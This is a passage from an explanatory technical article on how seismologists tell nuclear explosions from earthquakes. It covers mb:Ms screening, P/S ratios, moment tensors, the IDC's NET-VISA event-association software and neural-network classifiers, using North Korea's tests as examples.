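| February 2013 | 4.92 | 3.95 | 3.95 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| January 2016 | 4.82 | 3.92 | 3.83 | +0.09 | 0.90 |
| September 2016 | 5.09 | 4.17 | 4.16 | +0.01 | 0.92 |
| September 2017 | 6.07 | 4.91 | 5.39 | −0.48 | 1.16 |

Only the largest test is clearly on the explosion side. The last column helps to explain why. On the old line, the gap between the two magnitudes is

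$$m_b - M_s = 2.2 - 0.25\,m_b$$

which is 1.2 at magnitude 4 and 0.7 at magnitude 6. The rule therefore expected small explosions to have a wider gap than large ones. In the real tests the gap was close to 1 at every size, so the old line suited the big explosion and was wrong for the smaller ones.

In 2012, the British seismologists Selby, Marshall and Bower re-examined the rule using magnitudes of past explosions. Their *Electronic Supplement to mb:Ms Event Screening Revisited* lists sources for measurements published as early as 1972. They favoured a line with a slope of 1 instead of 1.25, which simplifies the rule to screening out an event if mb minus Ms is less than a fixed number. Any number below 0.90 would put all five tests in the table on the explosion side. A slope of 1 also makes physical sense, because if a small source becomes twice as strong without changing in other ways,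 both kinds of wave roughly double in size and both magnitudes rise by 0.3.

The margin for error needed correcting too. *Toward Joint Hypothesis-Tests Seismic Event Screening Analysis* (2012), from Los Alamos, treats screening as a statistical test of the hypothesis that the event was an explosion. With the usual margin, this test rejected the hypothesis for the 2009 explosion even when the line had a slope of 1. The Los Alamos researchers proposed a margin that, in simplified form, depends on two kinds of error:

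$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{station}}}{n}$$

The first term is the amount by which one real explosion differs from the typical explosion, and adding stations does not reduce it. The second is the scatter between stations, which averages out as the number of stations $n$ grows. With both terms included, the test no longer rejected the hypothesis that the 2009 event was an explosion.

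Koch wrote in 2010 that a revision of the IDC's criteria had "already begun". It is harder to establish how much of the 2012 proposal the IDC adopted. In 2015, *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* still listed mb:Ms among four "experimental provisional" criteria in use at the IDC.

Seismologists could recognise the flaw in the method because North Korea had announced both tests. If North Korea had carried out the 2009 test in secret and denied it, seismologists would have counted the explosion's strong surface waves as evidence for an earthquake.

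The cause of those strong surface waves is still uncertain. The 2015 conference abstract cites North Korea's first three tests as evidence that the physical basis of mb:Ms "is still not fully understood". One proposed explanation is that the explosions did limited damage to the rock above them. When a blast cracks and lifts that rock, the movement makes surface waves that partly cancel those from the blast, which lowers Ms. North Korea fired its devices under a mountain, deep for their size, which would have limited this effect. This would also explain the 2017 result, since the largest explosion did the most damage. But until someone confirms the explanation, nobody can be sure that a line adjusted to fit North Korea's tests would suit small explosions elsewhere.

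Even a well-placed line leaves many events unresolved. *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025) reports that mb:Ms screens out only about 40 per cent of events. Some shallow earthquakes, in which one block of rock rides up over another, have explosion-like magnitudes and so are not screened out. Ms can also be wrong. *Towards Assessing the Quality of Surface Waves in the Reviewed Event Bulletin* (Condon, Keeble and Selby, 2022) found that the software that matches surface waves to events sometimes assigns waves from a very distant event to a closer one. Such a mistake is easy to imagine for the 2009 test, because an event in the Ryukyu Islands about twelve minutes later sent somewhat larger surface waves to many of the same stations.

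### P waves against S waves

A perfectly round explosion in uniform rock would push outwards equally on all sides and make no S waves at all. Real explosions do make some, but usually fewer than earthquakes. Stations within one or two thousand kilometres of an event can measure the difference in a few steps. Software filters the recording to keep only rapid vibrations, typically 2 to 4 per second (2–4 Hz). It measures the amplitude $A$ in the time window when the P waves arrive and again when the S waves arrive, and takes the ratio:

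$$R = \log_{10}\frac{A_P}{A_S} - C$$

$C$ corrects for the path, because P and S waves lose energy at different rates as they travel. A high $R$ points to an explosion. The S waves are usually Lg waves, which bounce along inside the Earth's crust. The P waves are either Pg, which also travel in the crust, or Pn, which travel along the top of the mantle below it.

*Body-Wave Methods of Distinguishing between Explosions, Collapses, and Earthquakes* (Walter, Dodge and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference between explosions and earthquakes with two events in Nevada. Atrisco was a 138-kiloton nuclear test in 1982, and Little Skull Mountain was a nearby earthquake in 1993. Both had a magnitude of 5.7. A station in Utah, about 300 kilometres away, recorded large Lg waves from the earthquake but no visible ones from the explosion.

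The same method worked in North Korea. Walter and colleagues found that, at the Mudanjiang station in north-east China, all six tests had higher P/S ratios than earthquakes from the Korean Peninsula, the Yellow Sea and north-east China. They left out earthquakes whose waves had crossed the Sea of Japan, because oceanic crust can block Lg waves, and an earthquake that loses its Lg waves looks like an explosion. The separation therefore holds only for paths through continental crust, and a monitoring system would need another way to classify events on other paths.

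How well the P/S ratio separates tests from other events depends heavily on frequency. Kitov and Rozhkov compared the tests with six smaller nearby events, using an array in South Korea. At 1–2 Hz, the ratios were 0.53 to 0.97 for the last five tests and 0.29 to 1.00 for the smaller events, so the tests' range fell entirely within that of the smaller events. At 6–10 Hz, they were 2.25 to 2.82 for the tests and 0.43 to 0.89 for the smaller events. *Regional Seismic Discriminants Using Wave-Train Energy Ratios* reports the same trend for Nevada, with only marginal separation from 1 Hz upwards and better results above 4 Hz.

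Using more than one station also helps. At Mudanjiang, Kitov and Rozhkov's highest-frequency ratio for the January 2016 test was 1.18, barely above the 1.13 of one of the smaller events. The other tests recorded there had ratios between 3.3 and 3.7. The low value may come from how Kitov and Rozhkov measured the amplitudes, since Walter and colleagues separated all six tests at the same station. At two other stations, the January 2016 test's ratio was well above those of the smaller events, so a network would have classified it correctly anyway.

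Kitov and Rozhkov combined three stations using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an event is from the average of a group, relative to the scatter within the group:

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\mathsf T}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ holds the event's three ratios, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average for the explosions and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes their scatter. Kitov and Rozhkov expected only one real explosion in a thousand to exceed a $D^2$ of 16.2. In the highest frequency band, all the smaller events scored more than 21,000, and they called the probability of confusing the two groups "negligible".

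The threshold of 16.2 is much too low because it assumes the scatter is known exactly, when it was estimated from five explosions. The standard correction for such a small sample raises the threshold to about 7,200. The smaller events still pass in the highest band, but in the next two bands down some scored only several hundred, which is no longer convincing.

Kitov and Rozhkov warned against extending their result to ordinary earthquakes in the area, some of which might resemble the explosions more closely. The comparison by Walter and colleagues partly fills this gap because it includes natural earthquakes from across the region.

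The two studies disagree about the smaller events. Kitov and Rozhkov called them aftershocks of the tests. Walter and colleagues call three of the same events "probable earthquakes", because their P/S ratios match those of earthquakes and their timing doesn't suggest mine blasts. They reject "aftershocks" because the events occurred 4 to 8 kilometres north of the test site, similar events had happened there as early as 2014, and the events didn't die away as aftershocks normally do. If Walter and colleagues are right, Kitov and Rozhkov mislabelled at least half of their comparison group. The events would still be non-explosions, so the mistake wouldn't affect the test of P/S much. But a detector trained on these labels to recognise aftershocks would learn from the wrong examples.

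A harder problem is that nobody fully understands where an explosion's S waves come from. Walter and colleagues say this makes P/S hard to predict for a new depth or type of rock. To investigate, American scientists have been setting off chemical explosions surrounded by instruments in Nevada. Early results suggest that in hard rock the blast makes rapid S waves by forcing movement along existing cracks. The slower S waves seem to come mainly from other waves scattering off uneven rock near the source. If scattering produces S waves more effectively at low frequencies, that would explain why P/S is a poor guide below 2 Hz.

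P/S did not identify some Soviet tests well, all of them unusually deep for their yield. Several of North Korea's tests were probably also very deep for their yield, yet P/S identified all six. Walter and colleagues find this encouraging but say that the Soviet exceptions still need explaining. Until they are explained, a state might be able to hide a test by burying it deeply in the right kind of rock.

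The P/S ratio also fails to distinguish collapses from earthquakes. The collapse about eight and a half minutes after the 2017 test had a P/S ratio like an earthquake's. Walter and colleagues identified it by comparing low-frequency S waves with high-frequency ones, because the collapse produced few high-frequency vibrations. This second ratio can also separate explosions from earthquakes in Nevada's dry, porous rock, but not in North Korea. A detector trained only on Nevada's explosions could easily learn to rely on it and then fail in North Korea.

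The step from P/S to a learned detector is short. To judge the disputed event of May 2010, Kim, Richards and colleagues measured P/S at several frequencies for known earthquakes and known explosions. In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, they used these as training sets for a linear discriminant, which has the general form

$$F = w_0 + w_1R_1 + w_2R_2 + \dots$$

where each $R$ is the ratio at one frequency and each $w$ is a weight fitted to the training events. The sign of $F$ gives the verdict. People used physics to choose the inputs, and the data set the weights. A neural network that works on raw recordings has to find its own inputs as well, which takes many more examples.

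### The forces at the source

The moment tensor is a description of the source itself. It is a symmetric table of nine numbers, of which six can vary independently. The three on the diagonal describe forces that push apart or pull together along each axis, with the third axis vertical, and the others describe shearing. In idealised form, an explosion, an earthquake and a collapsing cavity look like this:

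$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{explosion}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{earthquake}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&-1&0\\0&0&-3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{collapse}}
$$

The average of the diagonal is the isotropic part, which measures the change in volume:

$$M_{\text{iso}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(M_{xx}+M_{yy}+M_{zz})$$

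It is positive for an explosion, zero for a pure earthquake and negative for a collapse.

To find the tensor, seismologists use a model of the local rock to calculate the seismogram that each of the six numbers would produce at each station. They then look for the combination that best matches the recordings. In matrix form this is $\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{G}\mathbf{m}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the recorded motion, $\mathbf{G}$ contains the calculated seismograms and $\mathbf{m}$ contains the six unknown numbers. *Identifying isotropic events using a regional moment tensor inversion*, an early study by Ford, Dreger and Walter, applied this method to 17 Nevada explosions, 12 earthquakes and 3 collapses. Walter and colleagues later called the separation between the three types clear.

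Hoggard, Scealy and Delbridge (2024), in *Seismic moment tensor classification using elliptical distribution functions on the hypersphere*, improved the step from tensor to verdict. If the six numbers are scaled to remove the size of the event, each event becomes a point on a sphere in six-dimensional space. Explosions cluster in one region and earthquakes in another. Earlier methods assumed that the clusters were round, so they judged an event by its angle from the centre of the explosions. Hoggard and colleagues found that the clusters are stretched, and fitted elliptical ones instead. They then used Bayes' rule to compare the two explanations:

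$$P(\text{explosion}\mid \mathbf{m}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{m}\mid \text{explosion})\,P(\text{explosion})}{p(\mathbf{m}\mid \text{explosion})\,P(\text{explosion}) + p(\mathbf{m}\mid \text{earthquake})\,P(\text{earthquake})}$$

This is a learned detector, though a small one. An elliptical cluster of this kind needs only about twenty fitted numbers.

Hoggard and colleagues applied the method to 140 explosions and 1,149 earthquakes in the western United States. It correctly classified 99 per cent of the explosions and 98 per cent of the earthquakes. The earlier success rate for explosions was 82 per cent, according to *End of nuclear secrecy?*, the Royal Astronomical Society's press release for the paper. That rate would mean about 25 missed explosions out of 140. The method missed only Crowdie, a nuclear test in May 1983, and DAG-1, a chemical explosion in a deep borehole in July 2018. It also identified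 all six North Korean tests.

The American success rates may be slightly too high. Eos, a geoscience magazine, called the American events a "test data set", but Vipul Silwal, a seismologist who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that they were the data "used to train the model". If they were used for both, the 99 per cent partly measures how well the clusters fit the same data they were built from. The effect is probably small, because the model has few fitted parameters and there were many events. The Korean tests are a better check of whether the method works in other regions, since they took place on another continent. Silwal also pointed out that the earthquake labels are assumptions.

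A 2 per cent error rate on earthquakes means about 23 false alarms in this data set. The IDC's bulletin lists roughly 60 events a day large enough for screening, so the same rate worldwide would give about one false alarm a day. Analysts could handle that, and combining the method with mb:Ms and P/S should reduce the number.

The press release overstates the case for the new method. It claims that several existing methods "failed to establish" that North Korea had carried out a nuclear test in 2017. But P/S clearly separated that explosion from earthquakes, and of the five tests in the table above, mb:Ms works best on that one. *Eos* makes the narrower claim that older classification methods misclassified North Korean tests of 2016 and 2017. That could well be true of methods that assumed round clusters, but it doesn't mean that seismologists were in doubt. The headline also calls underground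 tests "99% detectable", but the method only classifies events that stations have already recorded clearly enough to yield a moment tensor.

The tensor itself can be wrong, as Hoggard acknowledged to *Eos*. Ogden and colleagues at AWE Blacknest, the British government's centre for forensic seismology, tried to reproduce the tensors for the six North Korean tests, the 2017 collapse and five small earthquakes. Their best solutions formed three separate clusters, and at least half of every explosion's tensor was isotropic and positive. The solution for the collapse was less stable. They could shift each station's recording by a few seconds to compensate for errors in the rock model. When they used the shifts that had worked for the explosion minutes earlier, the collapse looked like an earthquake, though the fit to the recordings was poor. When they kept the best shifts but filtered out the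 lowest frequencies, it looked like an explosion, and they considered the fit "not unreasonable". They had used the same filter for the earthquakes and the first two tests.

Part of the difficulty is that surface waves from a source less than about five kilometres deep carry little information about two of the tensor's six numbers. They also can't separate the vertical push from the horizontal ones. On a vertical sensor, an explosion can therefore look the same as a source that stretches the rock in one direction and squeezes it in the others without changing its volume.

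This ambiguity is visible when seismologists report probabilities instead of a single best tensor. In *Probabilistic Source-Type Analysis for Seismic Event Classification*, Alvizuri of NORSAR considered the whole range of tensors that could explain the recordings of the 2017 test. He put the probability of an explosion at only 58 per cent, even though the test was by far the largest and clearest of the six. Most of the remainder went to a stretch-and-squeeze source (19 per cent) or to no standard type (14 per cent), and less than 5 per cent went to an earthquake. For screening, the low earthquake probability matters more, because it is enough to keep the event on the analysts' list. A state that wanted to accuse another of breaking the treaty would need to show that the event was an explosion.

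Moment tensors and mb:Ms both depend on slow waves, which are hard to see above the noise for events below about magnitude 3.5. P/S can work on smaller events, and NORSAR relied on it for the suspicious Lop Nor signal of 2020. P/S succeeded on North Korea's six tests, but even the smallest of them produced waves about twenty times larger than Lop Nor's, so that success can't show how reliable P/S is for a signal that weak.

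## NET-VISA, a learned detector used at the International Data Centre

P/S ratios and moment tensors can only classify events that have already been detected. Since 2001, the IDC has used a 1990s program called Global Association (GA) to group signals into events automatically. NET-VISA (Network Processing Vertically Integrated Seismic Analysis) is a learned program that does the same job from the same input.

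*NET-VISA*, a 2013 paper by Arora, Russell and Sudderth, reports that up to 90 per cent of a station's detections can be false. At the time, the Data Centre's GA software missed nearly a third of the events in the size range that matters for the treaty, and about half of the events it listed were not real.

### From events to arrivals

NET-VISA's input is a list of arrivals. An arrival is a detection together with its measurements: time, amplitude, direction, a guess at the type of wave, and slowness, which indicates how steeply the wave came up and so roughly how far it travelled. NET-VISA never processes the recordings themselves.

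GA tries out combinations of arrivals on a grid of possible locations and sorts the results by rules. Arora and his colleagues instead wrote down a probability model of how events produce arrivals, and how noise produces others. The software then searches for the set of events that best explains the whole list. In symbols, it looks for the largest value of

$$P(e,\Lambda,\xi,\eta\mid A)\;\propto\;P(e)\;P(\Lambda\mid e)\;P(\xi)\;P(\eta\mid\Lambda\cup\xi)$$

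Here $A$ is the full list of arrivals and $e$ is a proposed set of events. The explanation must put every arrival into exactly one of three groups: waves from the events ($\Lambda$), false arrivals caused by noise ($\xi$), and coda arrivals ($\eta$), which are late peaks in the tail of an earlier signal. The probability of an explanation is proportional to the probability of such events, times the probability that they would produce the arrivals assigned to them, times the probability that noise and coda would produce the rest.

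Physics fixes the framework of the model, and past data fill in the numbers:

| Part of the model | Fixed in advance | Learned from past data |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Ten times fewer events for each extra unit of magnitude; all depths down to 700 km equally likely | The worldwide rate, 4.6 an hour; a map of where past events happened |
| Travel | Standard tables of how long each type of wave takes to cover a given distance | How far real times, directions and slownesses stray from the predictions at each station |
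| Detection | The chance depends on magnitude, depth and distance | How strongly it depends on each, station by station |
| False arrivals | Equally likely at any time and from any direction | How many each station records in an hour, and their usual amplitudes |
| Coda arrivals | Each follows an earlier arrival at the same station | How often they occur, and how soon |

Arora and colleagues estimated these numbers from two and a half months of data from 2009. The data contained 1.16 million arrivals and 8,313 events in the Late Event Bulletin, which lists every event that IDC analysts save, including those too small for the Reviewed Event Bulletin. For stations with few recordings, they also used the average for the other stations.

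Relying on the map of past events is a problem for test-ban monitoring, because a state could test where no earthquake has ever happened. The model therefore draws 99.9 per cent of its location probability from the map and spreads the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over the Earth.

### Three stations and a false arrival

To decide whether a proposed event is worth keeping, the software calculates a score $S$. This compares the probability of the arrivals if the event happened with their probability if it didn't. A simplified version, which uses one type of wave and only the arrival times, is

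$$S = P(\text{event})\times\prod_{k}\begin{cases}p_k\,\dfrac{f(r_k)}{\nu_k} & \text{if station } k \text{ has a matching arrival}\\[6pt] 1-p_k & \text{if it has none}\end{cases}$$

where $p_k$ is the chance that station $k$ detects such an event, $r_k$ is the gap in seconds between the predicted and observed times, $f(r)=\tfrac12e^{-|r|}$ describes how such gaps usually spread, and $\nu_k$ is the station's rate of false arrivals per second. The software deletes any event with a score below 1.

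Suppose the chance of an event at a particular place and moment is one in 100,000, and each station records a false arrival every ten minutes on average. The ratio $f/\nu$ is then $300e^{-|r|}$. Stations A and B each record one arrival, and station C records two:

| Arrival | Chance of detection | Gap | Factor if the event caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 s | 164 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 s | 88 |
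| C, first | 0.5 | 0.5 s | 91 |
| C, second | 0.5 | 12 s | 0.0009 |

With the first arrival at C, the score is $10^{-5}\times164\times88\times91\approx13$, so the software keeps the event and treats the second arrival at C as noise. If C had recorded only the second arrival, the best explanation would be that C missed the event and the arrival was noise. C would then contribute a factor of 0.5, and the score would drop to about 0.07, so the software would delete the event even though the signals at A and B were unchanged.

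A station that records nothing also affects the score. If station C could detect nine in ten such events, its recording nothing would contribute a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.5. Older methods typically don't use missing detections as evidence.

In March 2009, two Australian stations recorded P waves from an event north of New Zealand. A New Zealand station recorded an S wave, but automatic processing missed the P wave before it. GA's rules don't allow an S wave without its P wave, so GA used an unrelated arrival in Argentina instead and placed the event nearly 700 kilometres from where analysts later put it. NET-VISA accepted the S wave alone and placed the event within about 250 kilometres of the analysts' location. The analysts then found the missing P wave by hand.

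The same case shows roughly how much the map matters. NET-VISA's solution scored 16.0 on a logarithmic scale, where an event needs a score above 0 to be kept. GA's location was much quieter, and its location term was 7.3 lower. That difference alone would have cut the score to 8.7, still enough to keep the event. But the same drop would eliminate an event that scored 5 in an active region, and a small secret test might well be that marginal.

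Removing the map isn't an easy fix. Arora, Arora and colleagues later tried it and got many more events, "but not necessarily of a better quality". When they combined a uniform location with the IDC's rules for what counts as an event, the results were similar to the existing model's but worse.

The search works by trial and error. The software takes each arrival in turn, uses its direction and slowness to guess a source, then tries to build an event nearby from the other arrivals. It reassigns each arrival to the event that best explains it, tests 100 random adjustments to each event's place, time and magnitude, and deletes events that score too low. It repeats these steps many times but is not guaranteed to find the best possible explanation.

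### How it compares with the older software

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data from March 2009 that they had kept out of training. They counted an event as found if the software placed it within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of one in the Late Event Bulletin. GA found 69.7 per cent of the 832 events and NET-VISA found 88.5 per cent, so GA missed about 252 and NET-VISA about 96. The claim that NET-VISA misses 60 per cent fewer events comes from this result. The share of false events among those NET-VISA listed was no larger than GA's.

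The gain was largest where data were scarce. Among events with stations on only one side, NET-VISA found 77 per cent and GA found 49 per cent. NET-VISA may have done worse on very deep events, probably because its model treats all depths as equally likely, though there were too few such events to be sure. NET-VISA also had a slight advantage because, unlike GA, it could start an event from an auxiliary station's arrival. The test used data recorded two weeks before the training data began, but from the same stations and earthquake zones.

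The IDC ran its own evaluation on three months of 2012, using the stricter Reviewed Event Bulletin, and found a real improvement, though somewhat smaller than the headline figure. GA missed 1,977 of 7,898 events and NET-VISA missed 1,084, a reduction of 45 per cent. Neither program could have matched 340 of the events, because the stations hadn't produced enough automatic arrivals. Excluding those events, the reduction is 55 per cent.

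The table shows the share of events that each program found in five comparisons:

| Data | Yardstick | GA | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, March 2009 | Late Event Bulletin | 70% | 88% |
| 27.5 hours after Japan's great earthquake, March 2011 | Reviewed Event Bulletin | 69% | 80% |
| Three months, 2012 | Reviewed Event Bulletin | 75% | 86% |
| One year, 2013 | 292 events confirmed by outside data | 34% | 46% |
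| July 2018 to July 2019, in operation | Reviewed Event Bulletin | 70% | 86% |

The comparison for 2013 is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on IDC analysts. Le Bras, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood*, used 292 events from the International Seismological Centre whose locations were known to within five kilometres. NET-VISA found 135 of them, and the analysts' Late Event Bulletin contained 126. Another 22 events were missing from the bulletin but appeared in at least one automatic list. The remaining 144 appeared in none of the lists, and many of them were presumably too small for the IMS to detect. NET-VISA located events less accurately, with an average error of 98 kilometres, compared with 81 for GA and 21 for the analysts.

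Regional catalogues also show that some of NET-VISA's apparent false alarms are real events. Arora and colleagues checked NET-VISA and the Late Event Bulletin against a catalogue of 132 events in the continental United States, drawn from a much denser network. The Late Event Bulletin had 3 per cent of these events and NET-VISA had 14 per cent. About nine in ten of the events that NET-VISA listed there were in the American catalogue.

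An outside study, *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, used bulletins from the IDC and the International Seismological Centre, along with China's national catalogue. It found NET-VISA generally better than GA, but NET-VISA missed some events that GA detected, so replacing GA with NET-VISA loses those events while gaining many others.

### North Korea's tests

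GA detected all six North Korean tests, so NET-VISA has to do at least as well. The clearest evidence comes from the February 2013 test, which was in the year of data that the IDC reprocessed with NET-VISA. The software found the test easily and gave it a logarithmic score of 821.5, about fifty times that of the event north of New Zealand.

During the evaluation, people asked whether the map of past events would make NET-VISA overlook explosions in seismically quiet places. For the 2013 test, the location term was −12.7, compared with −4.4 for the most favourable place that year and −23.8 for the least. In the least favourable place, the test's score of more than 800 would have been only about 11 points lower.

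This settles the question for an explosion of magnitude 4.9 that many stations recorded, but it is little evidence about a blast that only three or four stations barely detect. Punggye-ri was also not the least likely place on the map, perhaps because North Korea had already tested there twice. The sixth test, in September 2017, came soon after the IDC started running NET-VISA alongside GA, but its waves were more than ten times larger than those of the 2013 test, so finding it would be even weaker evidence about small explosions.

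NET-VISA gives an event a time, a place, a depth and a magnitude, but doesn't label it an explosion or an earthquake, so none of these results show whether it can tell the two apart. A score of 821.5 means only that an event certainly happened. Arora and colleagues suggested adding the moment tensor to the model, partly because it could help to separate explosions from earthquakes, but left this for future work.

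### Sixteen years from workshop to approval

The project grew out of a workshop that the CTBTO held in March 2009 to find uses for machine learning. Analysts first tested a version in 2012 and 2013, and the developers later added hydroacoustic and infrasound signals. NET-VISA has run in parallel with GA since 1 August 2017, according to a conference abstract (Bondar, 2019, *NET-VISA*), though Le Bras and colleagues date the start to July. At first the results didn't affect the bulletin.

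In January 2018 all analysts began using NET-VISA as an aid. They still reviewed GA's list first, then looked at extra events that NET-VISA suggested. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC bulletin production*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared 1,200 days after this change with two earlier periods of the same length. The Late Event Bulletin grew by 4.6 per cent, or about seven events a day, and the number of events that analysts added from automatic suggestions rose by 17.9 per cent.

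A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate NET-VISA's effect from changes in the network or in the number of earthquakes. But GA's own list shrank slightly over the same years, which Ali and colleagues attributed to fewer earthquakes, so extra seismic activity is an unlikely explanation. They recommended swapping the programs, so that analysts would start from NET-VISA's list and spend less time searching for missed events.

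The IDC deliberately moved slowly towards using NET-VISA. Kushida, Kebede and colleagues (2017) wrote that, given the organisation's role and "its international context", the IDC should be cautious about replacing a key part of its automatic processing. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) noted in *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* that the automatic lists are the first IDC products that would point to a suspicious explosion. A fault in these lists could delay an alert or make the IDC request data from the wrong auxiliary stations.

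The version of NET-VISA that ran from 2018 relearned many of its parameters every week from the latest 60 days of the Late Event Bulletin. To make the software more stable, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues proposed in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* (2025) that it learn them once from five to ten years of data and use them for a year or more. They proposed this because the weekly training could fail and interrupt operations, and because stations behave differently from season to season. They reported that the change raised the share of bulletin events that NET-VISA found only from 77 to 78 per cent. The main benefit is that the software treats similar signals the same way from month to month.

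The CTBTO's working group approved this version in 2025, after its experts reviewed six presentations on the plan. The CTBTO's annual report of June 2026 describes the approval as covering "provisional operations" and gives no date for the switch. Authorised users in member states will be able to get NET-VISA's list directly. They can also run the method themselves, because the software package that the IDC gives to national data centres includes a version of it (Keda, Graham and Villagrán, *IDC Software for NDCs, Status and Future*).

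### What the analysts' bulletin can check

Few learned systems are checked this regularly, since the IDC can compare the automatic list with the analysts' corrected one every day. But the comparison measures how well the software finds and locates events in the analysts' judgment, and nearly all of those events are earthquakes. Missing all six North Korean tests would have lowered a program's measured success rate for 2000 to 2024 by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

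The choice of measure also involves a judgment about which errors matter more. Shashkin and colleagues used a combined error measure that counts a missed event about ten times as heavily as a false one. That suits a centre where analysts can delete false events. But it gives every missed event the same weight, even though missing a nuclear test would matter far more than missing an aftershock in the Pacific.

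Analysts who work from NET-VISA's suggestions are still a good check on its false alarms. They look at the recordings, which NET-VISA doesn't use, and reject many of the events it proposes. Before the software went into operation, two analysts examined 116 extra events that it proposed from three days of data that had already been reviewed, and they accepted 42. Once it was in operation, 53 per cent of the events on its full list from July 2018 to July 2019 didn't appear in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, although some of those were real events too small to qualify.

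Analysts are a weaker check on NET-VISA's misses than on its false alarms. They can easily reject a listed event, but can add a missing one only after noticing it among thousands of unexplained signals. The 42 events accepted in the trial had all escaped the original review. Analysts do add events when they come across a strong unexplained signal, but as of 2020 they didn't search systematically for misses after going through the automatic suggestions. An event that no program suggests is therefore likely to be missing from the bulletin, in which case a comparison with the bulletin won't count it as a miss.

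So far, the comparison with the bulletin has probably been biased against NET-VISA, because analysts started from GA's list and were therefore more likely to keep GA's events and its groupings of signals. NET-VISA still matched more of the bulletin than GA did, which makes the result more convincing. Once analysts start from NET-VISA's list, the bias will favour NET-VISA, and its measured success could rise simply because the bulletin has become more like its list.

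Learning from the same bulletin adds a feedback loop. If NET-VISA tends to miss small events in some region, analysts will save fewer of them to the bulletin, and the retrained model will treat that region's signals as noise slightly more often. Training on five to ten years of data slows this loop but doesn't stop it. The slowing is greater while those years include bulletins that analysts built from GA's list.

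The IDC could keep the check independent with modest effort by having a few analysts build the bulletin for randomly chosen days without any automatic list, and by continuing to run GA in the background to see what NET-VISA misses. Outside catalogues can also provide an independent check where local networks are dense.

None of that would test how NET-VISA handles a hidden nuclear explosion. In 2019 Le Bras and colleagues planned to test this with synthetic signals from one explosion close to a large earthquake's aftershocks and another where the IMS is least sensitive. A state might hope to hide a test in either place, and the daily comparison with the bulletin is least likely to reveal a miss there.

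## Neural networks trained on past nuclear explosions

A neural network can classify an event, for example as an explosion or an earthquake, directly from the recording, whereas NET-VISA works from a list of arrivals and does not classify events. Seismologists have trained several networks on past explosions, including real nuclear tests, and usually report that about 90 per cent or more of the classifications are correct. It is much less certain that a network would do as well on a test at a new site, because most past tests took place at a few sites.

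### From a seismogram to a verdict

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination*, describe a typical design, a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its input is 50 seconds of ground motion in three directions, measured 40 times a second, which makes 6,000 numbers. The network slides short filters along the recording. At each position $k$, a filter multiplies the nearby measurements by its weights and adds up the results:

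$$h_k = \max\Big(0,\; b+\sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{j=0}^{J-1} w_{c,j}\,x_{c,k+j}\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is the motion in direction $c$, $w$ holds the filter's weights, $J$ is its length and $b$ is a constant. A filter whose weights rise and fall ten times a second gives a large output wherever the ground shook at that rate. Later layers apply more filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to longer patterns, such as a sharp P wave with little after it. Another layer condenses the result to 128 numbers. The last layer turns these into two scores, $z_X$ for an explosion and $z_Q$ for an earthquake, and converts the scores to a probability:

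$$p(\text{explosion}) = \frac{e^{z_X}}{e^{z_X}+e^{z_Q}}$$

The weights start out random. For each training recording, the program calculates a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the correct label. The penalty is about 0.1 if $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 if $p$ is 0.1. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and goes through the data many times. Kong and colleagues stopped training once the accuracy on separate validation recordings had not changed for 30 rounds.

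In this procedure, the network can lower the penalty by using any pattern that tends to occur with a label, even one unrelated to explosions, so it doesn't have to use the physics of the source.

### Many recordings of few explosions

A recording depends on more than the source. At each frequency $f$, the strength of the recorded vibration is roughly a product of three terms:

$$U(f) = S(f)\,G(f)\,I(f)$$

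$S$ is the signal the source sent out, $G$ is the effect of the rock along the path, and $I$ is the effect of the instrument and the ground under it. The network's classification should depend on $S$. But if many explosions took place at one test site, their recordings at a given station have nearly the same $G$ and $I$. The path or the station may then be easier for a network to recognise than the explosion. Kong and colleagues similarly warn that networks may rely on an event's location or timing.

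Suppose a network had learned only to recognise seismic waves from the Nevada Test Site and the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If its builders tested it on other recordings from those two sites, it would find nearly every explosion. But it would miss every Chinese and North Korean test, and it would classify an earthquake under the Nevada site as an explosion.

Memorising a few places is less of a danger with quarry blasts, because they are numerous and widespread. Linville, Pankow and Draelos (2019), in *Deep learning models augment analyst decisions for event discrimination*, trained networks on five years of events in Utah. The networks agreed with the analysts more than 98 per cent of the time, and in 70 per cent of the disagreements the analysts' label was wrong. As Linville and colleagues point out, the training data came from many thousands of separate sources, so memorising a few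 of them wouldn't have worked.

The labels used to train a network can depend on where events happened. *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination* (Kharita, Denolle and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 recordings from the US Pacific Northwest. Analysts had labelled an event as an explosion if it resembled a quarry blast or happened near a known quarry. A network that learned where the quarries are would reproduce many of these labels, including any that were wrong.

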